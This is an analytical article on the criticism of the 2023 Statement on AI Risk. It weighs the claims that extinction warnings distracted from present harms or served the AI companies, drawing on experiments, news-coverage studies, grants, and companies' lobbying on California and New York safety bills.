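# Criticism of the 2023 Statement on AI Risk as distraction and hype

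## What the Statement said and who objected

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 researchers, engineers and executives had signed it by the day of release, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced AI. Other researchers objected the same day. Some thought the warning drew attention away from damage that AI was already doing. Others thought it served the companies whose heads had signed it, or that nobody had produced evidence for it. Critics often made these complaints together, although the complaints rest on different facts and the critics disagreed about much else.

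Extinction risk here means the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Writers on the subject often use the broader term "existential risk", which also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. CAIS chose the narrower term and gave no probability, date or account of how extinction might happen. The Statement also does not distinguish existing AI from future AI. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, made that distinction in interviews. He told Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press that nobody was claiming that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, posed such a danger, and that he wanted people to act before some later system did.

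### Why a single sentence

*AI industry and researchers sign statement warning of 'extinction' risk* (Fung, 2023) reported, citing a tweet by Hendrycks, that the idea for the Statement came from David Krueger, a computer scientist then at the University of Cambridge. Krueger had been worried since 2012, when he followed Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures on deep learning and concluded that the method might produce superintelligent machines within a few decades. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had gone to Montreal to study hoping the experts would have good reasons not to worry, but had found that nobody was really thinking about it. He said that for most of his time in the field, extinction was a "taboo topic" and researchers feared that raising it would harm their careers.

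In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. In the technical sense, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A researcher who worries in private but believes that colleagues would laugh has a reason to keep quiet. An anonymous survey only partly removes that reason, because it does not show which colleagues agree, as a public list of names does. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, expressed the same hope. It said the organisers wanted to bring the subject "further into the overton window", meaning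 the range of opinions that people can voice in public without embarrassment.

The Statement is one sentence and contains no argument, so it relied mostly on its list of signers to make its point. This partly explains why so many critics attacked the signers and their motives.

Hendrycks also had a reason for leaving out policy. He told the New York Times that CAIS had not wanted to push a menu of "30 potential interventions", since a long list "dilutes the message" (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). People who disagreed about which danger was most likely, or about what governments should do, could still sign. But because the Statement was so broad, signing it committed nobody to anything, and a chief executive could sign and continue training larger models.

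### Who signed, and who did not

CAIS first showed the text to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton. The text then reached the large AI companies, where some employees signed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, and most newspapers named these three chief executives in their opening paragraphs. Microsoft's chief technology officer and its chief scientific officer also signed. The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* reported 38 signers from Google DeepMind.

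The academics who signed included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Andrew Barto, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, also signed. Signatories from outside the field included the climate scientist Alan Robock, the environmental writer Bill McKibben and Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) confirmed the signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

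The signers don't divide as neatly into academics and executives as either side's summaries suggest. CAIS sorts them into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", with Hassabis and Amodei in the first group and Altman in the second. It lists David Silver as a professor with two affiliations, Google DeepMind and University College London. Whether a count of signers shows a warning from scientists or from industry therefore depends on how such people are classified.

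CAIS noted in its press release that leaders from Meta had not signed, but gave no reason. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, became one of the best-known opponents of the warning. Hendrycks also soon had ties to the industry. Time's *Dan Hendrycks* describes how he became safety adviser to xAI, the company Elon Musk launched in July 2023.

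### The pause letter and an older quarrel

Two months before the Statement, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The philosophy news site Daily Nous reprinted this pause letter on 29 March 2023 in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). The letter raised concerns from the loss of fulfilling jobs to the "loss of control of our civilization", and said that "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions about such risks. More than 1,000 people signed within days, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

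O'Brien reported that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign the pause letter and rejected its call for a voluntary pause. In May, senior people at all three companies signed the Statement. Unlike the Statement, the pause letter asked them to do something. Hendrycks thought this showed the advantage of a short text that many people could agree on. A sceptic could also take it as a sign of how little signing the Statement required of them.

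Several critics had also made similar objections to the earlier pause letter. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, and all four promptly rejected it. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Their reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, was published by Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. It attributes the harms of "so-called AI" to the acts of people and corporations, and calls for regulation focused on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited supporters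 of the Future of Life Institute, which had issued it, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

By then, the *Stochastic Parrots* paper had already contributed to Gebru and Mitchell losing their jobs at Google, where they led the AI ethics team in 2020. They wrote the paper with Bender and McMillan-Major, who were at the University of Washington. It covered the risks of ever larger language models, including the energy used in training, the prejudices in text gathered from the web, and readers' tendency to mistake fluent output for understanding. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru replied with conditions for staying. In December 2020, Google treated that reply as an immediate resignation, but Gebru calls it a dismissal. Mitchell then searched company correspondence for evidence of how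 Google had treated Gebru. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, citing the removal of confidential files.

This history helps to explain why the reaction in 2023 was so heated. Hinton left Google that May, saying he wanted to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, and the press treated his departure as a major event. Hendrycks called the Statement a "coming-out" for people who had kept their fears private. The idea that people in the industry were only now daring to speak must have seemed strange to those who remembered 2020. The signers included Marian Croak, whom Google had put in charge of its responsible-AI research in the same month that it fired Mitchell. None of this makes Krueger's account of a taboo false, since researchers who talked about extinction did risk ridicule from their colleagues. The risk for those who documented faults in their employer's products was trouble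 with the employer.

### Three kinds of critic

The best-known objections came from people who study present harms, meaning damage attributed to AI systems already in use. These harms include bias, surveillance, false information, exploited labour and the unlicensed use of people's data. In a 2023 essay for Scientific American, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna also listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. Besides the four *Parrots* authors, this group includes Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal; Sasha Luccioni, who measures the environmental cost of AI at the company Hugging Face; and Deborah Raji, who audits deployed systems for errors and bias. They differ in emphasis, but they generally start from what a particular system has done to particular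 people and then ask which company is answerable.

LeCun and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches and invests in AI, objected for nearly the opposite reason. They expect AI to be controllable and very beneficial. Ng answered the Statement a week later in *Existential Risk?*, a letter to readers of his newsletter. He wrote that he respected the scientists who had signed but was baffled by their fears, and he regarded AI as part of the solution to threats such as pandemics. In a public debate with Bengio, LeCun granted that human-level AI was coming but argued that people would not build it if it were dangerous.

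Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) took a third position in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the day the Statement was released. They argued that the danger lies in the people who control AI. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, Jeremy Howard a founder of the research group fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan a computer scientist at Princeton. They reasoned that a negligent or malicious person using AI could do any harm a rogue AI might do, and that this was more likely and could happen sooner. They added that the industry leaders who signed the Statement were the people best placed to use AI to gather wealth and power.

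The three camps disagree with one another, starting with how capable the technology is. The *Parrots* authors wrote of "imagined" digital minds, while LeCun works towards human-level machines and looks forward to them. Lazar and colleagues wrote that AI capabilities leapt forward in 2023, perhaps making a rogue system more likely. If they are right, the complaint that the signers exaggerated what AI can do is weaker.

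The critics also disagree about regulation and the companies. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors want binding rules for products already on the market. LeCun and Ng worry that rules made out of fear will hold back useful research. Lazar and colleagues asked whether there is "anywhere, a democratic majority" for creating godlike AI. That question is awkward for LeCun, who was trying to build human-level systems at one of the richest companies in the world. Critics of corporate power could welcome his doubts about extinction but could hardly share his confidence in the companies building AI.

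Among the critics, the researchers of present harms and Lazar's group have the most similar views. Lazar and colleagues wanted to empower people who had warned of AI's harms for years without receiving as much attention. But they also thought extreme future risks belonged in the conversation, though they should not dominate it, and they endorsed precaution against dangers that have not yet appeared. Bender and Hanna, by contrast, called the potential to wipe out humanity "imagined".

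Some people agreed across these divisions. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported on a separate declaration against AI harms, whose supporters included Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind. Alondra Nelson, who had left the Biden administration that February, shared the declaration and cited the view of a policy group at the Institute for Advanced Study that both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" needed urgent attention. Hendrycks made a similar argument in defence of the Statement.

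### Four separate claims

The critics agree on so little that it makes more sense to assess their claims than to assess them as a group. Their objections amount to four claims.

- **Distraction:** talk of extinction takes attention, money or political effort away from present harms.
- **Company interest:** the warning benefits the firms whose heads signed it. It might do so as advertising, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful (the hype claim). It might also do so through regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve the industry.
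- **Lack of evidence:** nobody has shown a credible route from AI to extinction, or given grounds for thinking it likely.
- **False comparison:** AI does not belong beside pandemics and nuclear war, whatever else is true of it.

Critics tended to make several of these claims together. IAPP's *A view from DC* quotes a short passage on the pause letter in which Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor made all four. They called the risks in the letter speculative, said that it "distracts from the real issues", considered its nuclear-style containment mindset "a poor fit for AI", and concluded that it worked to the companies' advantage.

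Logically, though, some of these claims could be true and others false. A company can profit from a true warning, as a maker of smoke alarms does. Talk of extinction could crowd out work on wrongful arrests even if the danger were real and well documented, or it could be baseless without crowding out anything. Proof that Altman signed for commercial reasons would be little evidence of why Barto or Robock did, and no evidence of whether the risk exists. The comparison with nuclear war is also a separate question, because AI might threaten everyone's life and still require quite different remedies from those that governments use on warheads.

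## Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms

Bender made the best-known version of the distraction claim in a tweet on the day CAIS released the Statement. "When the AI bros scream 'Look a monster!' to distract everyone from their practices," she wrote, people should do as Scooby-Doo does and take off the mask. The practices she listed were data theft, heavy energy use, the scaling of biases and the pollution of the "information ecosystem". Goudarzi (2023) quoted the tweet in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

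The tweet accuses the signers of distracting people on purpose, but a sincere warning could crowd out other subjects just as easily. The argument is that newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time, so a warning that everyone might die takes the headlines, and policymakers respond to the headlines. People who work on wrongful arrests or stolen data would then find it harder to get a hearing, a grant or a law. Any of these steps could fail, so evidence about one doesn't settle the others.

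Critics said that talk of extinction distracted the public, regulators or both. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, Luccioni called the Statement "a misdirection of public attention" away from data consent, the legality of the companies' systems and the false information they produce. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute, said the talk distracted both regulators and the public. Bender and Hanna wrote in Scientific American that research reports from corporate laboratories "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Whittaker said in June 2023 that "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking the debate over what regulation should solve.

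Raji asked why something should need the label "existential risk" to matter. This objection would hold even if attention were unlimited, because a wrongful arrest looks trivial when importance is measured against extinction.

The journal Nature took up the claim in an editorial that June, writing that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply). Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* that people and institutions have finite attention, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves it. The problems they thought were neglected included climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. In UW Medicine's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker and her co-authors worried that talk of catastrophe also hid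 AI's benefits in medicine. These critics differ on what talk of extinction draws attention away from, which makes the claim harder to test.

### The "yes/and" reply

Hendrycks answered that societies can manage several risks at once, and that the right attitude was "yes/and" rather than "either/or". He said it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. CAIS's press release named present harms, and the introduction above the Statement mentioned a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI".

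But newspapers printed the Statement, a single sentence with no room to mention these harms. Hendrycks's reply also concerns what societies can do, while the critics were predicting what this society would do.

Two days after the release, the two sides met on the news programme Democracy Now! (*Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*). The guests were Bengio; Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute; and Tawana Petty, policy director of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Petty said that women such as Gebru and Joy Buolamwini had warned about existing harms for years while the mostly white men now speaking up had paid no attention. These harms included face recognition at protests and false arrests in Detroit.

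Tegmark said he strongly supported everything Petty had said, but refused to choose between the risks. He compared the distraction claim to a demand that doctors stop preventing cancer because it distracts from preventing strokes. He added that infighting helped the technology lobby. Bengio called the charge of inattention to present harms false, citing his work on the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI. He also argued that new regulation would help against every kind of risk, and that a democracy destabilised by disinformation would be worse at preventing extinction. Petty agreed that the groups should collaborate, but said that ethics researchers had never refused to, and that companies had dismissed them.

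Tegmark's comparison is weaker than it sounds. Cancer and stroke researchers do compete for grants, and they have large, established budgets, while AI policy in 2023 had few officials and few bills. The comparison also doesn't answer Petty, who complained largely about whom journalists and executives had listened to in the past, and a promise to work on everything from now on doesn't make up for that.

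### What people think after reading the headlines

The link between headlines and public opinion is the easiest to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three online experiments whose hypotheses they had preregistered, or filed before collecting data. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3.

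Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening lines, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on each scale. An asterisk marks effects that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

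| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential harm seem more possible. Most ratings of immediate harm also rose slightly, when they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from it. In Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the two about equal in impact.

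The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted p = 0.051, with the usual threshold at 0.05). Study 3 didn't reproduce it. Study 3 was the better test because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one, but it included no Britons, who had made up half of Study 2. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than their title.

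These experiments measured opinion after a few minutes' reading, and a year of news coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also rate every risk as serious, whereas a committee with time for one hearing has to leave something out. The experiments did not measure effects on legislative time, funding or newspaper space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the result as evidence against "a simple individual-level distraction hypothesis" and regards the questions about institutions as open. Hoes made a similarly careful claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that long-term discussion does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

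A later survey, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), did force people to choose between messages. It tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to see which would move them to act, for example by signing a petition. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups.

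The result was inconvenient for Trippenbach and his co-authors, who take extinction risk seriously and want the public to demand action on it. It also counts against the distraction claim, at least for the public, because a message that moves so few people is unlikely to be drawing them away from worries about their jobs. Trippenbach and his colleagues also report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the Statement.

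However, they also point out that when the public doesn't rank an issue highly, elites and institutions largely determine the policy. Officials could spend their time on extinction while voters worry about something else. If the Statement distracted anyone, it was probably editors, funders and governments.

### The argument laid out in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the distraction claim into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

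- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that these effects, if real, distract from present harms. Swoboda and his co-authors asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They found most of the links unsupported. For instance, investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm.

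One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so they are not neutral. They also present the argument in a form that is easier to refute. Three of the four effects concern companies or money, and none concerns limited attention, which the critics' case needs most. They address attention only under the second premise, where they reply that it is "not always zero-sum". A critic could accept this and still think attention was zero-sum in 2023.

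Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. Someone who fears biased systems may want developers to remove prejudice from training data, which someone who fears an AI takeover may think useless. They leave open how often such choices arise.

### Newspapers and grants

Studies of news coverage give the claim little support. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort the harms described in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks such as job losses and political deception appeared in 50.6% of the articles, legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations and discrimination in 32.9%, and existential risks in 7.24%. These figures pool almost three years of coverage, so they could hide a few weeks in mid-2023 when extinction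 dominated the news. Each article also counts equally, whether it was a front-page story or a short item.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 opinion pieces about AI from leading newspapers in Sweden, where Tegmark is a familiar expert in the national media. The latest piece was from October 2023. Over time, pieces about short-term risks increased more than pieces about long-term ones. The sample is small, but if talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms, pieces about long-term risks should have increased more.

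*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) gives the critics slightly more support. After ChatGPT's release, the share of AI articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warning language became up to three times as common. Language that describes a risky situation but need not specify who or what is at risk grew faster than language about particular things at risk. That fits a complaint that the alarm was becoming vague, though it doesn't show that reporters stopped covering any particular harm.

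It is harder to judge whether the Statement drew money away from work on present harms. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites more than $600 million received by the Future of Life Institute as a sign of the concern about existential risk. But the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin gave that money in 2021, so the Statement can't have attracted it. Funding for work on present harms did not obviously fall after the Statement. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

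This evidence doesn't show what would have happened without the Statement. ChatGPT made every subject connected with AI more prominent, so work on present harms could have gained money and coverage but still received less than it would have without the Statement. The evidence does rule out the simpler prediction that such work would shrink.

### Bletchley Park and after

The best evidence for the distraction claim is the AI Safety Summit that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth covered harms to society, including threats to democracy and civil rights. The summit lasted only two days, and the organisers gave most of that time to extreme risks.

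Some objections came from the AI industry. Nick Clegg of Meta warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges", and Aidan Gomez, head of Cohere, also criticised the emphasis on existential risk.

The summit's organisers said that they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or job losses, which they thought existing international processes and national governments could handle better. Swoboda and colleagues defend the summit's focus by comparing it to that of a climate summit, which concentrates on global warming although air pollution and habitat loss matter too. This defence holds only if someone else is dealing with the present harms. The US government, at least, was doing so. Two days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that addressed bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement.

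Later American policy doesn't show extinction crowding out other subjects either. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised systems, but signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by US state AI committees with research on how people interact with computers. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the committee reports. AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones appeared in 48% of the research papers but in none of the committee reports. Committee reports are a rough guide to legislators' concerns, but these committees had not become preoccupied with rogue AI.

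Narayanan said in 2023 that the pause letter distracted from the real issues. Responding to the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, he wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, and had thought so for more than a year. He said the feared effects had not occurred, either on individual opinion or on the coalitions that influence policy. In his view, people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, though they were unwilling to work together.

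Bender has not changed her position. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her telling the BBC that the companies direct attention elsewhere and "never mind the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation". The coverage figures tend to support her on the environment. Allaham and colleagues found environmental risks in only 1.86% of articles, about a quarter of the share for existential risks. The gap was widest in right-leaning outlets, which reported the most on existential risks and largely ignored environmental ones, so the outlets' politics may explain part of the gap.

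## Whether the warning served the companies that signed it

Bender told Vice that the Statement looked like "a media stunt" that took the focus off present harms and painted the companies' technology as "way more powerful and effective than it is". Other critics said the companies could also benefit in other ways, such as from rules that would keep out competitors. Of these criticisms, only the claim of hype requires the warning to be exaggerated.

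### How a warning could pay

The hype claim is that warning of extinction can promote AI, even though few firms advertise that their products might kill people. A technology that could end the world sounds powerful, and AI companies pitch their products to customers and investors as powerful. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote on Twitter that the companies wanted people to think "we've split the atom again", when their systems were using human data to guess words, pixels or sounds.

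Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against five AI developers, quotes Altman predicting in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime "there will be great companies created". Critics can fairly cite the remark as a sign that he never saw the danger as a reason not to build AI. But he made it before OpenAI existed, so the warning can't have started as a way to advertise ChatGPT.

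There is little direct evidence that warnings attract money. On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published an essay on the dangers of AI and announced that the company had delayed its next model. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading. The shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, and one morning's rise can have many causes. At most, the rise suggests that talk of danger doesn't deter investors.

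Regulatory capture would work through the cost of compliance. A licence or an outside audit takes a small share of a large company's revenue, but the expense could stop a start-up from competing or volunteers from giving their model away. An established company can therefore gain from a strict rule it can meet, and legislators are more likely to pass such a rule when they are frightened.

Whittaker thought the companies gained most from when the danger was supposed to arrive. She told the Guardian in June 2023 that companies that heeded Gebru's warnings would have to change their business and structure, while people who heeded Hinton's could "sit around a table at Davos and feel scared". Calo argued similarly that dealing with AI's effects on labour, privacy or the environment is expensive, and that guarding against a machine that somehow wakes up is not.

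Whether a warning about AI risk serves AI companies depends on the remedy it proposes. The pause letter raised similar fears, but the halt it proposed would have badly hurt the leading companies.

Gebru objected to the way the warnings described AI. At RightsCon, a digital rights conference held in Costa Rica that June, she said that "ascribing agency to a tool is a mistake" and a diversion tactic (Ryan-Mosley, 2023, *It's time to talk about the real AI risks*). She added that the people who talked this way were the same people who had invested billions of dollars in the companies. A company is responsible for defects in its products, but it can seem less responsible for a chatbot's failures if people think the chatbot has plans of its own.

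An AI system's ability to act on its own doesn't necessarily relieve the company that built it of responsibility, however. A dog acts on its own, and the law still holds its owner liable for a bite. Talk of rogue AI would help the companies only if courts and legislators treated a system's independence as an excuse.

### Ideology as the motive

Gebru has also offered an explanation in which profit matters less. She and Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies ideas about human extinction, argue that a family of ideologies drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most things the human mind can. They call the family TESCREAL, after the initials of its members:

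- **Transhumanism** aims to improve human beings through technology.
- **Extropianism** is an optimistic, libertarian branch of transhumanism from the 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism** expects machines to surpass human intelligence and transform the world.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, looks forward to merging with machines and spreading through space.
- **Rationalism** here means the online community devoted to better reasoning that grew up around the forum LessWrong.
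- **Effective altruism** is the movement whose online forum carried the announcement of the Statement.
- **Longtermism** gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future.

Gebru and Torres trace these movements partly to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that followers see AGI as either the way to utopia or the greatest threat to it, and that either belief can persuade someone to build it before someone less careful does. The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* reported on a talk in which Gebru asked why anyone would "attempt to build some undefined system that kind of sounds like a god".

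Altman's 2015 remark fits this account better than it fits the hype claim. So does the more than $5 million that CAIS received in 2022 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. But if ideology motivated the executives, they meant what they said, and critics can't also accuse them of inventing the danger to sell software.

The account is also too broad, because it groups people who want to build AGI quickly with people who want governments to forbid it. It is incomplete as well, since it offers no obvious explanation for signers such as Robock, a climate scientist, or McKibben, who has criticised attempts to re-engineer human beings.

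### Applying the test to everyone

The usual reply to the charge of self-interest is that many signers had no AI products to sell. Barto, Robock and Kane did not run AI companies, and Hinton had given up a senior post at Google.

Whittaker did not accept that Hinton's departure from Google proved he was independent. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, published weeks before the Statement, she said that Hinton had not supported her when she organised Google workers against a military contract, or Gebru and Mitchell when they lost their jobs. Hinton had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker took him to mean that such harms did not threaten him, a man with millions of dollars and investments in AI start-ups.

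Her complaint about solidarity is serious, but it concerns Hinton's conduct, not his argument. His investments are more relevant to whether he acted out of self-interest, though they hardly explain why he would campaign for strict limits on the companies he had invested in.

The dispute over motives intensified in late October 2023, when LeCun wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were doing "massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture. He told Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research, and that a handful of companies would control AI as a result. Ng told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and change.

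Hinton answered that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. He called this a "datapoint" that did not fit Ng's conspiracy theory. Hassabis said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. Hinton's answer is evidence against the claim that companies invented the fear, but not against a weaker claim Ng could also make, that companies used a fear other people sincerely held.

LeCun and Ng also had a stake in the outcome. LeCun's employer, Meta, was giving away its Llama models, and a licensing system for powerful models would have threatened that strategy. Ng invests in AI companies. If Altman's stake discredits his warning, theirs discredits their criticism too.

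What people say after they change jobs is a slightly better guide. Hinton kept warning after he left Google, and LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 without changing his view, so neither seems to have been repeating his employer's position.

### What the companies lobbied for

The companies' conduct is easier to check than their motives. On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the Statement, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to withdraw licences. He added that the rules should not hold back small companies or open-source projects. The following week he said OpenAI might "cease operations" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's draft AI Act.

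Vice linked OpenAI's threat to leave Europe with a clause requiring summaries of the copyrighted data used in training, which could have exposed the company to competitors and lawsuits. Bender thought the draft showed European regulators "not falling for the AI hype", which gave companies a reason to change the subject. Altman said within days that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

In June 2023 Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022. The company had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high-risk", a category that carries heavy obligations. The text that the European Parliament approved that June did not put them in that category. Altman was asking for a new licensing requirement in the United States while his company worked to soften a European law that was close to adoption. This is the best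 support for Whittaker's view that companies prefer to discuss future rules.

American states then wrote laws about catastrophic risk, so the companies had to take positions on the kind of rules their leaders had seemed to want.

| Bill | What it required | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Reasonable care against catastrophic harm, and the ability to shut a model down | Opposed it | Asked for changes, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Both opposed it |
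| California SB 53 (2025, law) | Published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Asked that following federal or European arrangements count as compliance | Endorsed it | Trade groups with Google as a member opposed it; Meta welcomed it once signed |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, law) | At first, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm; after amendment, mainly safety plans and incident reports | Welcomed the amended version | Criticised the first version as too broad; welcomed the amended one | An industry group with Meta as a member opposed the first version |

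SB 1047 and SB 53 don't fit the simple account of regulatory capture, in which established companies support strict laws that fall hardest on newcomers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the heaviest duties in SB 53 apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Ng and other opponents argued that SB 1047 would harm open-source projects, because a developer who gives a model away can't control what others do with it. But the bill would have placed that burden first on Meta, one of the richest companies in the field.

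An industry can also capture rules by weakening them, which fits the record better. Nearly every company said it wanted regulation, but companies much more readily supported laws that make a developer publish its plans than laws that could stop it from releasing a model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political committee that campaigned against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly.

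Anthropic is a partial exception. It gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates in favour of AI regulation. In 2024 it wanted California to wait until harm occurred before taking a developer to court, but by November 2026 Amodei was proposing that government be able to block both the release and the internal training of a dangerous model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that he also wanted any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further.

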